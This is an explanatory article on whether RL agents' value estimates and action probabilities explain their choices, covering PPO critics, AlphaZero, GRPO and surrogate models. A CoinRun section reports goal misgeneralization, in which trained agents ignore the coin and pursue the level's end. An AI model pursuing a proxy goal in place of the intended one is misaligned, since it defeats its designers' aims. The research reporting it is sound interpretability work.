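# Whether an agent's value estimates and action probabilities explain its decisions

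## What are value estimates and action probabilities, and what would explain a decision?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks one of the available actions. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then supplies a new state and a number, the reward, which the designers set up to be high when things go the way they want. These agents can play video games and make simulated robots walk. Many of them are neural networks with thousands of weights or more, and the weights have no labels explaining why the agent chose an action.

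Many of these agents output value estimates and action probabilities that a person can read. The value estimate is the agent's learned prediction of the reward still to come. The action probabilities give the chance that the agent takes each available action in its current state. Together, these numbers seem to explain a decision, for example that a robot went left because it expected more reward there. Whether they do depends on how training produces them and on what one wants from an explanation. The field has not settled this question, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, reports no consensus even on how to classify them.

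### Return, value and advantage

The policy, written π(a|s), is the agent's rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action.

The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, such as one game or one trip through a building. Designers usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

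G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes three steps later counts as 7.29.

A value is an expected return. V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a in s and follows its policy after that. V is therefore the average of the Q-values, weighted by the action probabilities, and the advantage of an action is its distance from that average:

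V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the advantage as measuring whether an action is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour.

Reward and value are easy to confuse, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this confusion first among its practical pitfalls. A corridor may give no reward and still have a high value because of where it leads. Value depends on the agent's policy as well as on the world. If a robot becomes clumsier further down the left-hand corridor, Q(left) falls even though the corridor hasn't changed. The agent also rarely has the exact quantities, so it has to use an estimator, as *Subjective functions* (2025) notes for the advantage.

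### A robot at a junction

Take a robot at a junction where it can go left or right, with Q(left) = 5 and Q(right) = 4. To act, it needs probabilities. A common way to get them is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

π(a|s) = exp(h(s,a)/T) / Σ_b exp(h(s,b)/T)

Here h(s,a) is the score of an action, and the temperature T sets how strongly the probabilities depend on differences between the scores. If the robot uses its Q-values as scores at temperature 1, it goes left with probability 0.73 and right with probability 0.27. V is then 0.73 × 5 + 0.27 × 4 = 4.73, and the advantages are 0.27 for left and −0.73 for right.

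The Q-values put left ahead by one point, and the temperature alone determines how often the robot goes right anyway, so the 0.73 doesn't measure confidence that left is better. At temperature 0.5 the same Q-values give left a probability of 0.88, and at temperature 2 they give 0.62. Lowering the temperature also raises V, because a robot that goes left more often can expect a higher return (assuming it never comes back to this junction, so that the Q-values don't change). As the temperature approaches zero, the robot always goes left, V rises to 5, and the advantage of left falls to zero. The best action in a state can therefore have an advantage of zero simply because the agent always takes it.

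A value estimate of 5 also doesn't show what the reward is for. At γ = 0.9, a single immediate reward of 5 and a reward of 0.5 at every step forever both have a value of 5.

Even the level of the value estimates is partly a matter of convention. Schulman and colleagues discuss a known result on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra terms to the reward. If we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, every Q-value in s falls by Φ(s), and so does V(s), so the advantages stay the same. With Φ = 3 at the junction, the robot would have Q-values of 2 and 1 and a V of 1.73, and it would behave exactly as before. Shaping of this kind preserves the gap between two actions' Q-values in one state, but it may remove a drop in V from one state to the next.

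### How training produces the numbers

The simplest way to learn values is regression on returns. The agent acts for a while, and the training program adds up the discounted reward that followed each visit to a state. It adjusts the value network to bring its outputs close to those totals. Schulman and colleagues fitted their value function by minimising the squared error. Over many trips through the junction, about 73 in 100 go left and return 5 on average, while the other 27 return 4. The single number with the smallest squared error is the mean, 4.73.

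Values can also come from later estimates. Here the training program does not wait for the episode to end. It compares the estimate for a state with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and the gap between them is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, applies the same idea to Q-values. Saulières gives its update as

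Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ in the next state. Suppose the robot goes right, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state whose best Q-value is 4. At γ = 0.9 the target is 4.6, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for right moves from 4 to 4.06. If the 4 for the next state was too high, part of that error has now travelled back to the junction. The maximum matters for anyone who reads the result. Q-learning estimates the return of an agent that picks the best action from the next state onwards, and an agent that still makes random moves to explore is not that agent.

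An agent with Q-values needs no separately learned policy, since it can just take the action with the highest one. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. They follow the gradient

E[ Σₜ A(sₜ,aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

which makes an action more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In an actor-critic agent, one part (the critic) learns the value estimate, another part (the actor) outputs the action probabilities, and the training program uses the critic's estimates to work out the advantages. When V is correct, the temporal-difference error averages out to exactly the advantage of the action. When V is wrong, the one-step estimate is biased, and the bias goes into the policy.

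The junction shows why "better than expected" is the right description. Suppose the robot's actor starts with scores of 5 for left and 4 for right and learns with a step size of 1. The robot goes right and collects a return of 4, which is 0.73 less than the 4.73 the critic predicted. The update therefore lowers the score for right to 3.47 and raises the score for left to 5.53, which increases the probability of left from 0.73 to 0.89. If the robot had gone left and collected 5, the probability of left would also have risen, but only to 0.76.

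Designers also decide how far ahead a value estimate reaches by setting a discount factor, γ. Consequences more than about 1/(1−γ) steps away contribute little to the estimate. For their simulated two-legged robot, Schulman and colleagues got the best results with γ between 0.99 and 0.995. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, so the values mostly covered the next second or two of an episode that could last 20 seconds. They set the undiscounted total reward as the goal and used the discount only to reduce noise in learning, so their agents' value estimates predict a different quantity from the one that training is meant to maximise.

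The actor and critic can share a network or use separate ones. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates them because gradients from the value estimate made the policy network overfit. It also trains the policy network to predict the advantage, in order to improve learning. A readable output can therefore be left over from training, and the agent may not use the critic when it acts.

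### Three meanings of "preference"

Saying that the robot "prefers" left could mean several things. Reinforcement-learning textbooks use "action preference" for the score h(s,a) that goes into the softmax. This score is not an amount of reward, since adding 1,000 to both scores at the junction leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scores also need not converge. If left really is better, policy-gradient training keeps widening the gap between them while the Q-values stay at 5 and 4. After a single update, the actor's scores were 5.53 and 3.47, which were already useless as predictions of return.

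"Preference" can also mean the ordering of actions by their Q-values. In this sense, the robot prefers left because 5 is more than 4. Q-values are estimates of expected reward under a particular policy, so their ordering can be wrong. It can also differ from the ordering of the action probabilities when a separate actor produces the probabilities.

When people ask what an agent prefers, they usually mean what its choices favour across situations. A robot that goes left at one junction might favour left turns, short corridors, or corridors with a charging point. The value estimates of 5 and 4 fit all three preferences equally well. To tell which preference the robot has, one would have to move the charging point to the right-hand corridor, or lengthen the left-hand one, and see where the robot goes.

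### What an explanation has to do

An explanation of why the robot went left has to be understandable to people. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) follows Doshi-Velez and Kim in defining interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human understands. Its method first converts the screen into meaningful features, on the grounds that raw pixel coordinates would make interpretation impossible. By the same standard, a value estimate of "4.73" is not enough, because a reader can conclude little from it without knowing the reward scheme, the discount factor and the values of other states.

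The explanation also has to match the agent, or people will act on an explanation that is clear but false. A common check is fidelity, the share of states in which the explanation and the agent choose the same action. *ReShap* (2026), a work on interpretable reinforcement learning, reports fidelity for decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression fitted to agents from three training algorithms. But a rule can have high fidelity without showing what the agent responds to. In each of two Atari games, one agent in *ReShap* took the same action throughout its recorded play, so a rule that always names that action would match the recording perfectly. Two rules can also agree in every state the agent has visited and still depend on different features of those states.

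This is why we also want to know what would have changed the choice. A counterfactual explanation identifies the part of the input that would have to be different for the output to be different. The Q-values at the junction show that left would lose its lead if its value fell by more than 1, but they don't show whether a closed door or a low battery would cause that. Saulières, drawing on a survey by Gajcin and Dusparic, notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

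Finally, an explanation should help someone do something, such as predict the agent's next move, choose between two agents, know when to trust one, or repair it. Testing this requires studies with people. In the human study in *ReShap*, participants answered four questions about a decision tree, each with values for three features, and the study recorded their answers, time taken and ratings of trust. The answers are better evidence than the trust ratings, since people can trust an explanation that is wrong.

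What explains a decision also depends on which "why" someone is asking. Saulières separates explanations of a single action, of a sequence of actions and of a whole policy, and an explanation of the robot's choice at one junction may not explain its preferences in general. Even for a single action, a person may want to know what was good about going left or what made the network output "left". The comparison of 5 with 4 is relevant to the first question, but it answers the second only if the Q-values were used to select the action.

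### Four ways to use the outputs

Many explanations use a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to reproduce some output of the agent, which people then read instead of the agent. Saulières lists 34 works that build a surrogate for the policy, and half of them use decision trees. Value estimates and action probabilities can enter such a model at different points.

An agent's value estimates and action probabilities can serve as targets for a surrogate model. The Atari paper trains a surrogate on readable features to predict which action the agent will take. At the junction, the target could be the action "left", the probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, or the Q-values 5 and 4. If the target is only "left", the surrogate doesn't learn to distinguish this junction from one where the Q-values are 50 and 4.

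The same numbers can instead be inputs to the surrogate, either alongside features of the state or in place of them. The surrogate might then produce a rule such as "if the probability of left is above one half, predict left". This rule is short and will often be right, but it doesn't refer to any corridor, door or charging point.

A designer can also use the outputs to weight the training examples. A wrong turn at the junction lowers the return by 1. At a junction where the Q-values are 5 and 4.9, a wrong turn lowers it by 0.1, so it makes some sense to give the first junction ten times as much weight when fitting the surrogate. The finished rules contain no Q-values, although the Q-values influenced which mistakes the rules make.

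One can also read the agent's numbers directly, by following V through an episode or comparing Q(left) with Q(right) at the moment of choice. This avoids the risk that a surrogate differs from the agent, but it does not show whether the choice depended on those numbers or which features of the corridor produced them.

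## Do the value estimates take part in choosing the action, and do they agree with the policy?

Whether a value estimate affects a decision depends on the program that turns the network's outputs into actions. In a deep Q-network (DQN), the value estimates determine the action. The network outputs one estimate, called a Q-value, for each action, and the program picks the action with the highest Q-value. Replacing the Q-values with random numbers would make the agent act at random.

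For a DQN robot at the junction, "it went left because 5 is more than 4" is therefore a correct description of the computation. Only the order of the Q-values matters, so the robot would also go left if they were 50 and −3. Good choices are therefore not evidence that the estimates are accurate forecasts. A DQN doesn't produce action probabilities, and if someone derives them from its Q-values, they depend on the temperature that person picks.

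### The critic in PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used way of training actor-critic agents, does not use the value estimate to choose actions. The program draws each action from the actor's probabilities alone. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) give a thought experiment in which a trained actor-critic agent plays as before after its value network is replaced with a random function. They report no experiment, but one is hardly needed because the result follows from the agent's design.

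The argument covers only the critic's output. If the actor and critic share their early layers, training the critic also shapes the features the actor uses, and randomising those layers would wreck the policy. V may then correlate with the action probabilities because both come from the same features, so the correlation doesn't show that V caused the choice.

During training the critic does affect the policy, but the policy need not absorb the critic's errors. Suppose the robot's critic is badly wrong and predicts 10 at the junction, where the correct value is 4.73. If the training program computes advantages from full returns, going left now has an advantage of −5 and going right one of −6. Each trip lowers the score of whichever action the robot took. But the robot goes left 73% of the time, and the average change in the score for left works out as

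0.73 × (−5) × 0.27 + 0.27 × (−6) × (−0.73) = 0.197

The correct value of 4.73 gives the same 0.197, as would any other number, because the critic's prediction cancels out. An inaccurate critic makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction. This holds only when advantages are computed from full returns. Many PPO agents compute them partly from later value estimates, and errors in those estimates bias the policy.

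### AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, uses both outputs whenever it moves. Its network takes in a position and outputs a probability p(a) for each move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The program then builds a tree of possible continuations by Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and keeps choosing the move with the highest

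Q(s,a) + c · p(a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, Q(s,a) is the average of v over the positions they reached, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates N and Q along the path. After a fixed number of simulations, the program picks its actual move with probability proportional to N(s,a)^(1/τ), where τ is a temperature.

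Suppose 16 simulations have run and c is 2. Move A has a probability of 0.8 from the network, 12 visits and a Q of 0.1. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 4 visits and a Q of 0.5. The formula gives A 0.1 + 0.49 = 0.59 and B 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82, so the next simulation tries B, even though the network's policy output gave A four times the probability. The second term also shrinks as visits accumulate. After 1,600 simulations, 800 of them through A, it is only 0.08 for A, and the choice of move to simulate depends almost entirely on the values.

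Neumann and Gros conclude that a random value head would make AlphaZero's play almost random, while a uniform policy head would only degrade it somewhat. Their case is weaker here than for PPO, because the size of each effect would have to be measured. With a few dozen simulations per move, the policy head still has a lot of influence. Near the end of a game, the search can also reach finished positions, where the program uses the result determined by the rules instead of v.

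The same network's value output can affect the choice of action in one program and have no effect in another. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine built on AlphaZero's method, normally searches with both its policy and value outputs, but people also run its policy head without search. In that mode, the value head plays no part in choosing moves, just as a PPO critic plays no part in choosing actions.

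### Language models trained without a critic

Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training language models. Each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. With PPO, the critic is usually an extra copy of the language model that outputs a value for each token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a learned baseline, and notes that in practice it predicts the return minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Even a perfect value estimate would then combine the answer's expected score with this penalty, which most readers wouldn't think of.

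Many developers have since dropped the critic. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, attribute this to the engineering burden of a second large model and to the good results of critic-free methods, which often do better when the critic fits poorly. The best-known replacement is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes K responses to the same prompt, and the training program compares each response's reward Rᵢ with the mean of the group:

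Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_K)/K

(The original version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, so the correct responses get an advantage of 0.5 and the others get −0.5. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a mistaken step that the model later corrected. A variant compares each response with the mean of the other three, which gives 2/3 and −2/3 and only rescales the advantages by a constant factor.

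A model trained in this way has action probabilities but no value estimate. The group mean isn't a substitute, because it describes the prompt and not how a particular response is going. To get a value for a half-written answer, someone has to train a new predictor or sample many continuations, and the result is an outside measurement of the model rather than the model's own estimate.

Critics may come back into use. Venkatraman and colleagues give the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as the reference answer or the solved grid of a Sudoku. In their four comparisons, all with a 4-billion-parameter model and two or three runs each, this critic led to the highest training reward, with the largest gain on Sudoku. An ordinary critic did worse than the group mean on Sudoku, where judging a half-filled grid means solving much of the puzzle. But the extra information makes the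 critic's estimates less useful in one respect for explaining the policy's decisions. If V drops because the latest digit doesn't match a solution that only the critic saw, the drop reflects information the policy couldn't have taken into account.

### How accurate are learned critics?

A critic that plays no part in choosing actions could still help explain the agent if its predictions were accurate. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested this on simulated robots, including a two-legged walker. On states held out from training, the critics' predictions were close to their training targets, but the walker's critic was off by about 50% when compared with the actual returns.

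Both results can be true because the critic's training target is its own previous estimate plus an estimated advantage, which also depends on the critic. The critic can get close to that target and still be far from the true returns. At the robot's junction, a 50% error on a value of 4.73 would be about 2.4, more than twice the difference in value between going left and going right.

Ilyas and colleagues also compared the critic with a much better value function, fitted to 5 million samples, and with no baseline at all. The better function reduced the noise in the policy's updates considerably more than the critic did. Yet agents trained with no baseline earned almost ten times less reward than agents trained with the inaccurate critic. A critic can evidently predict poorly and still be very useful for training, so an agent's skill is not a reason to trust its V. Marchesini and Amato (2023)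 reported in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* that value networks still get stuck in local optima and struggle to fit the actual return. Searching among perturbed copies of the value network improved both its predictions and the agents' returns.

Value estimates are easier to check in language models, because a researcher can stop a response at any token, sample many continuations from there, and average their rewards to closely approximate the true value. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) did this with 256 continuations per state. At the last position it tested, an ordinary PPO critic ranked pairs of states correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a critic with privileged information did so about 94% of the time. Both critics were worse at picking the single best state. On a scale where 0 is chance, the ordinary critic scored about 15% and the privileged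 one about 50%.

Much of the trouble seems to come from critics learning how hard the question is but little about the answer's progress. *Hista and Numca* (2026) found that a PPO critic's estimates collapse towards the average reward for the prompt, which GRPO gets without a critic. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls a similar effect "value flattening" and traces it to the training data. If only the final answer earns a reward, every token of a response has that reward as its target, which pushes the critic towards similar values throughout. The effect also appeared in a small artificial decision problem and grew with the number of states. A response may therefore contain important steps even if its value estimates stay flat.

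The critic may even get the direction of a change in value wrong. *TPPO* (2026) compares the change in the critic's value estimate, V, between two points of a response with the change estimated by sampling. When rewards come only at the end and training uses full returns, the advantage at each point is the final reward minus V. If V rises between the two points when the true value falls, their advantages are in the wrong order. A person reading V as a commentary on the response would also credit the step that lowered the true value.

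All four of these 2026 works propose improvements to critic training, so the researchers had a reason to look for cases where the standard critic fails. Venkatraman and colleagues, who also propose a new method, did find an ordinary critic that beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles. But the general finding agrees with that of Ilyas and colleagues, who were not proposing a replacement, and it has now appeared in both simulated robots and language models.

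### When AlphaZero's outputs contradict each other

In AlphaZero both outputs help to choose the move, so one might expect training to keep them consistent. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that nothing in the loss function requires it:

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1) and π is the distribution of moves that the search produced. The first term pulls v towards z, the second pulls p towards π, and the third keeps the weights θ small. No term compares v with p, so the network can give a winning move a high probability while predicting a loss.

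To measure such contradictions, Grupen and colleagues turn the values into a second policy. They look one move ahead, take the value of the position after each legal move, and apply a softmax at temperature 1:

π_v(a|s) = exp(v(s′ₐ)) / Σ_b exp(v(s′_b))

They then compute how far the agent's usual policy π_p is from it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_KL(π_p||π_v) = Σₐ π_p(a|s) log(π_p(a|s) / π_v(a|s))

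The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π_p puts more weight on moves that have little weight under π_v. Here π_p is the policy after search, which already depends on the value head. The measure therefore compares a one-step lookahead with a deeper search, and some of the difference may come from the search correcting a bad value estimate.

The experiments used Tic-Tac-Toe, a version on a 4×4 board, and Connect Four. All three are solved games, so the researchers could look up the true value of a position. In Tic-Tac-Toe they checked every legal position. AlphaZero soon played optimally, yet many of its value estimates were badly wrong. Error was measured as the squared difference between the estimated and true values, with a maximum of 4. An error above 1 means that the network rated a loss as more likely than a win in a won position, or the reverse.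 The distribution of errors had one peak above 1 and another above 3.5, where the estimate was close to the opposite of the true result. Errors above 3 made up about 4% of positions, judging from the figures for the improved version. In some positions the policy picked the winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

The errors were largest in positions that had rarely or never come up in training. They are hard to notice when an agent plays well, because it seldom reaches such positions and because search makes up for some of the bad values. Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern in Connect Four, with networks of many sizes and 300 simulations per move. The value error grew as positions became rarer, even though a conventional solver needs less time for the rare ones. Someone who uses V to understand an unusual game will therefore be relying on it where it is least accurate.

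To find positions with large value errors in the two larger games, Grupen and colleagues made trained agents take the least probable move at each turn for 100,000 games. They kept the endgame positions in which the value error exceeded 1, which left 10,241 positions in 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. The average divergence was 1.41 in 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.975 in Connect Four. Because these positions were chosen for their bad values, the figures don't show how often the value estimates and the policy disagree in normal play.

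The measure has a flaw of its own as well. Values lie between −1 and 1, so π_v can never be sharp. Take a position with four legal moves, one of which wins while the others lose, and suppose the value head gets all of them exactly right. The winning move then receives

e¹ / (e¹ + 3e⁻¹) = 0.71

If the search policy puts all its weight on that move, the divergence is −log 0.71, or 0.34 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This counts as misalignment under the measure, even though the outputs agree completely. With one winning move and six drawing ones, which is possible with Connect Four's seven columns, π_v gives the winning move 0.31 and the divergence is 1.17, higher than the 0.975 reported for the faulty positions. If all four moves win and the search settles on one of them, the divergence is 1.39, although that choice is consistent with the value estimates.

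The divergence can be small even when the policy and the values favour different moves. Suppose the search policy gives two moves probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and their values are −0.1 and 0.1. The second move has the higher value but the lower probability, yet the divergence is only 0.02.

In the same work, Grupen and colleagues also trained an AlphaZero from random starting positions, so that it saw every Tic-Tac-Toe position many times. It made almost no large value errors, but its divergence was higher than that of the ordinary AlphaZero. They take this as evidence that an accurate value function can still be inconsistent with the policy. The limit on π_v seems a simpler explanation for at least part of the result, since accurate values combined with a decisive search policy produce high divergence even when the two don't conflict.

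The contradictions are real, because the value errors can be measured in solved games independently of the divergence. Grupen and colleagues also reduced both the value errors and the divergence by letting the agent choose some of its training moves from π_v and by adding, for each position, the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy whose value differed most from the original's. In 4×4 Tic-Tac-Toe, the average value error on the difficult positions fell from 2.63 to 1.20 and the divergence fell from 1.41 to 0.327. In Connect Four, the error fell from 2.36 to 1.29 and the divergence fell from 0.975 to 0.425.

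### Newer evidence from board games

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared 60 complete Connect Four games per version of AlphaZero with a perfect player, and found that standard AlphaZero is strong but repeatedly gives up winning positions. The value loss also spiked throughout training, so two snapshots of the same agent might give quite different value estimates for the same position. Merging the policy and value outputs can impair learning. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network that used a single output for both policy and action value learned 9×9 Go far less well than one with separate heads.

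The newest direct comparison of the two outputs uses Leela Chess Zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 chess puzzles that the policy head gets wrong even though the correct move ranks first partway through the network. It compares the value head's estimates for the positions after the correct move and after the policy's preferred move. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value head gave the correct move better winning chances. This comparison needs only the order of the two values, so it avoids the problem with π_v.

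But the 97.0% comes from a heavily selected set of puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues kept only those in which the policy finds the rest of the winning line once it is given the first move, and one would expect a good value head to detect the win in such positions. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the two heads disagree in ordinary chess. It does show that the value head can be right when the policy is wrong, the reverse of the Tic-Tac-Toe examples. With search, Leela would put almost all its weight on the correct move, so in these puzzles the value head's ordering of moves predicts the full engine's choice well and the policy head's own choice very badly.

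### The CoinRun agent and the wall

In the board games, the two outputs rank different moves as best. A video game experiment suggests that the actor and critic can also learn to track different things. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth a reward of 10. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what the reward was for.

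Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin, the critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A reader would conclude from these estimates that the agent's goal is to reach the wall.

They then let the agent walk through the end wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, and fell after the agent passed through. An agent acting on that estimate would stop at the wall or come back to it, but the actual agent carried on to the right all 114 times it reached the wall. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned "move right" and the critic something closer to "get to the wall".

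Nobody could have noticed this difference between the actor and the critic in the training levels, because moving right, reaching the wall and getting the coin all coincided. Neither part of the network had any experience of the far side of the wall. The critic's peak at the wall may not reflect a goal. A critic predicts reward, and in training an agent beside the wall was about to collect 10 with nothing left to kill it. Discounting explains little of the rise in value, since at the discount factor used, 0.999, a reward 35 steps away still counts for 97% of its size. The rest presumably comes from the falling risk of dying before reaching the coin. On this reading, the critic had learned a fairly sensible forecast of reward for the training levels, and it would be a mistake to treat that forecast as a description of the actor's goal.

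The experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that V shows an actor-critic agent's preferences. It is stronger evidence than the argument from design, which shows only that the critic could differ from the actor without affecting play. In the experiment the two did differ, even though they shared most of their layers. But the experiment covers only one game with one artificial change, and the critic tests don't appear to have been repeated in 2025 or 2026. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reproduces the wider phenomenon in other environments, but it does so by scoring the trained policies on the unintended goal, so its evidence is about behaviour and doesn't involve the critic.

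*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether PPO agents in CoinRun can ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help improved performance under every method tried. But when the method relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked for help only after it had already gone wrong.

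## What does a surrogate show when it predicts actions from the agent's own outputs?

Since the value estimates and the policy can disagree, one might try to use data to determine which of them accounts for the agent's choices. One could record V, the Q-values, the action probabilities and the chosen action at every step, then fit a small decision tree or a logistic regression that predicts the action from the other numbers. If the fitted model were accurate and had a large coefficient on V, V would seem to be a reason for the agent's choices.

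No published study seems to have tested a surrogate that predicts an agent's actions from its own value estimates and action probabilities. The nearest work, such as *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, predicts the action from features of the state. Even without a test, most of the result is known in advance, because the agent draws its action from the same probabilities that the surrogate takes as input.

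### The accuracy ceiling

Take an agent that gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program draws a random number and picks an action accordingly. The state, the value estimates and the weights can affect the draw only through these three probabilities:

P(a | π, V, Q, s) = π(a|s)

The best prediction is therefore the first action, which is right 60% of the time. Someone who understood every weight in the network couldn't do better. A surrogate that guessed each action as often as the agent takes it would do worse, at 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Over many states, the highest accuracy anyone can expect is the average of the largest probability:

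ceiling = E[ maxₐ π(a|s) ]

If an agent samples its actions, and its most likely action has probability 0.60 in half of its states and 0.98 in the other half, a surrogate can predict at most 79% of the actions on average. A surrogate that scores 85% on a large test set was probably given information it shouldn't have, such as the next state.

The surrogate can reach the accuracy ceiling just by naming the most probable action. Trained agents often put most of their probability on one action, so this accuracy can also be high in absolute terms. V doesn't improve the score either when the surrogate is judged on its predicted probabilities instead of its single best guess. In the example, a model that outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average log loss of 0.90 nats, compared with 1.10 for equal odds, and no extra input can lower the model's loss.

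Predicting a DQN's actions from its Q-values is circular because the agent is programmed to choose the action with the highest Q-value. A surrogate that learns this rule predicts every action correctly, or 92.5% of them if the agent has four actions and picks one at random on a tenth of its steps.

### What a coefficient on V means

Suppose a PPO robot's value estimate, V, is high near a charging point, and the robot goes left there with probability 0.95. If a surrogate model's only input is V, high values will predict left turns. PPO doesn't use V to choose actions, so V predicts them only because it is correlated with the action probabilities. If the probabilities are added as inputs, the coefficient on V should shrink to about zero.

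The coefficient on V may not shrink if the regression has the wrong form. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of going left, log(p/(1−p)), are a linear function of the inputs. They are not a linear function of p itself. They are 1.0 at p = 0.73, 2.9 at 0.95 and 4.6 at 0.99, so they rise much faster as p approaches 1. If V is highest in the states where p is close to 1, the regression will use V to make up for the rise that a linear term in p misses. Using the log-odds as the input instead of p solves this problem, because the correct model then has a coefficient of 1 on the log-odds and 0 on V.

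Noise in the recorded probabilities has a similar effect. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated days on which heat raises both ice-cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between sales and deaths. When they controlled for people's rough ratings of the heat instead, a statistically significant link remained in 92% of simulated datasets of 120 observations. Larger samples make such false findings more likely, because the leftover correlation becomes easier to detect. An agent's log may contain millions of steps, so rounding the probabilities, or taking them from a slightly older copy of the network, could make V spuriously significant.

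Neuroscientists have faced the same confusion between value and policy. Many studies reported neurons in the striatum, a deep brain region, that encode the values of actions. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated a learner that adjusts its probability of choosing an action directly, without computing values, and neurons whose firing followed that probability. A standard regression on estimated action values classed 38% of these neurons as value neurons, compared with 9.5% expected by chance. Adding the learner's choice as another predictor reduced this only to 36%. These regressions predict neural activity rather than actions, but they face the same difficulty because the estimated values and the policy are correlated.

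They also found that 42% of simulated neurons whose firing only drifted at random were wrongly classified as value neurons. The firing rates and the learned values both changed slowly, so successive trials weren't independent. An agent's outputs can also drift within an episode, which is a reason to take data from many separate episodes.

Conditional probing is a better test of whether V adds anything. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues developed it for language models (*Conditional probing*, 2021). One model is fitted on the baseline inputs alone and another on the baseline plus the new input, and the first score is subtracted from the second. When the baseline is the action probabilities and the target is the current action, adding V should not improve the score. If it does, the likely causes are a badly specified model, noisy records or a leak.

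The same test is more useful for other targets, where the answer isn't known in advance. It's also better than comparing a model given only V with one given only the probabilities, because V could predict the target less accurately and still contain information that the probabilities lack.

### Predicting from the values alone

A surrogate that sees the value estimates but not the action probabilities can fail to predict the agent's actions, at least for agents that don't use their value estimates to act. It tests whether the values rank the actions as the policy does, so it needs a value for each action. The value of the current state, V, is a single number that doesn't show whether left is better than right. If the critic only outputs V, one can try each action in a simulator and score it by the reward plus the discounted V of the next state.

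A surrogate's accuracy should be compared with a floor as well as a ceiling. The obvious floor is the accuracy of always guessing the agent's most common action. Suppose that action makes up 45% of the agent's steps, the ceiling is 60%, and the values-only model scores 55%. The model has then gained 10 of the 15 points available above the floor. For the Atari agents in *ReShap* that never varied their action, the floor was 100%, so even a perfect score would have shown nothing.

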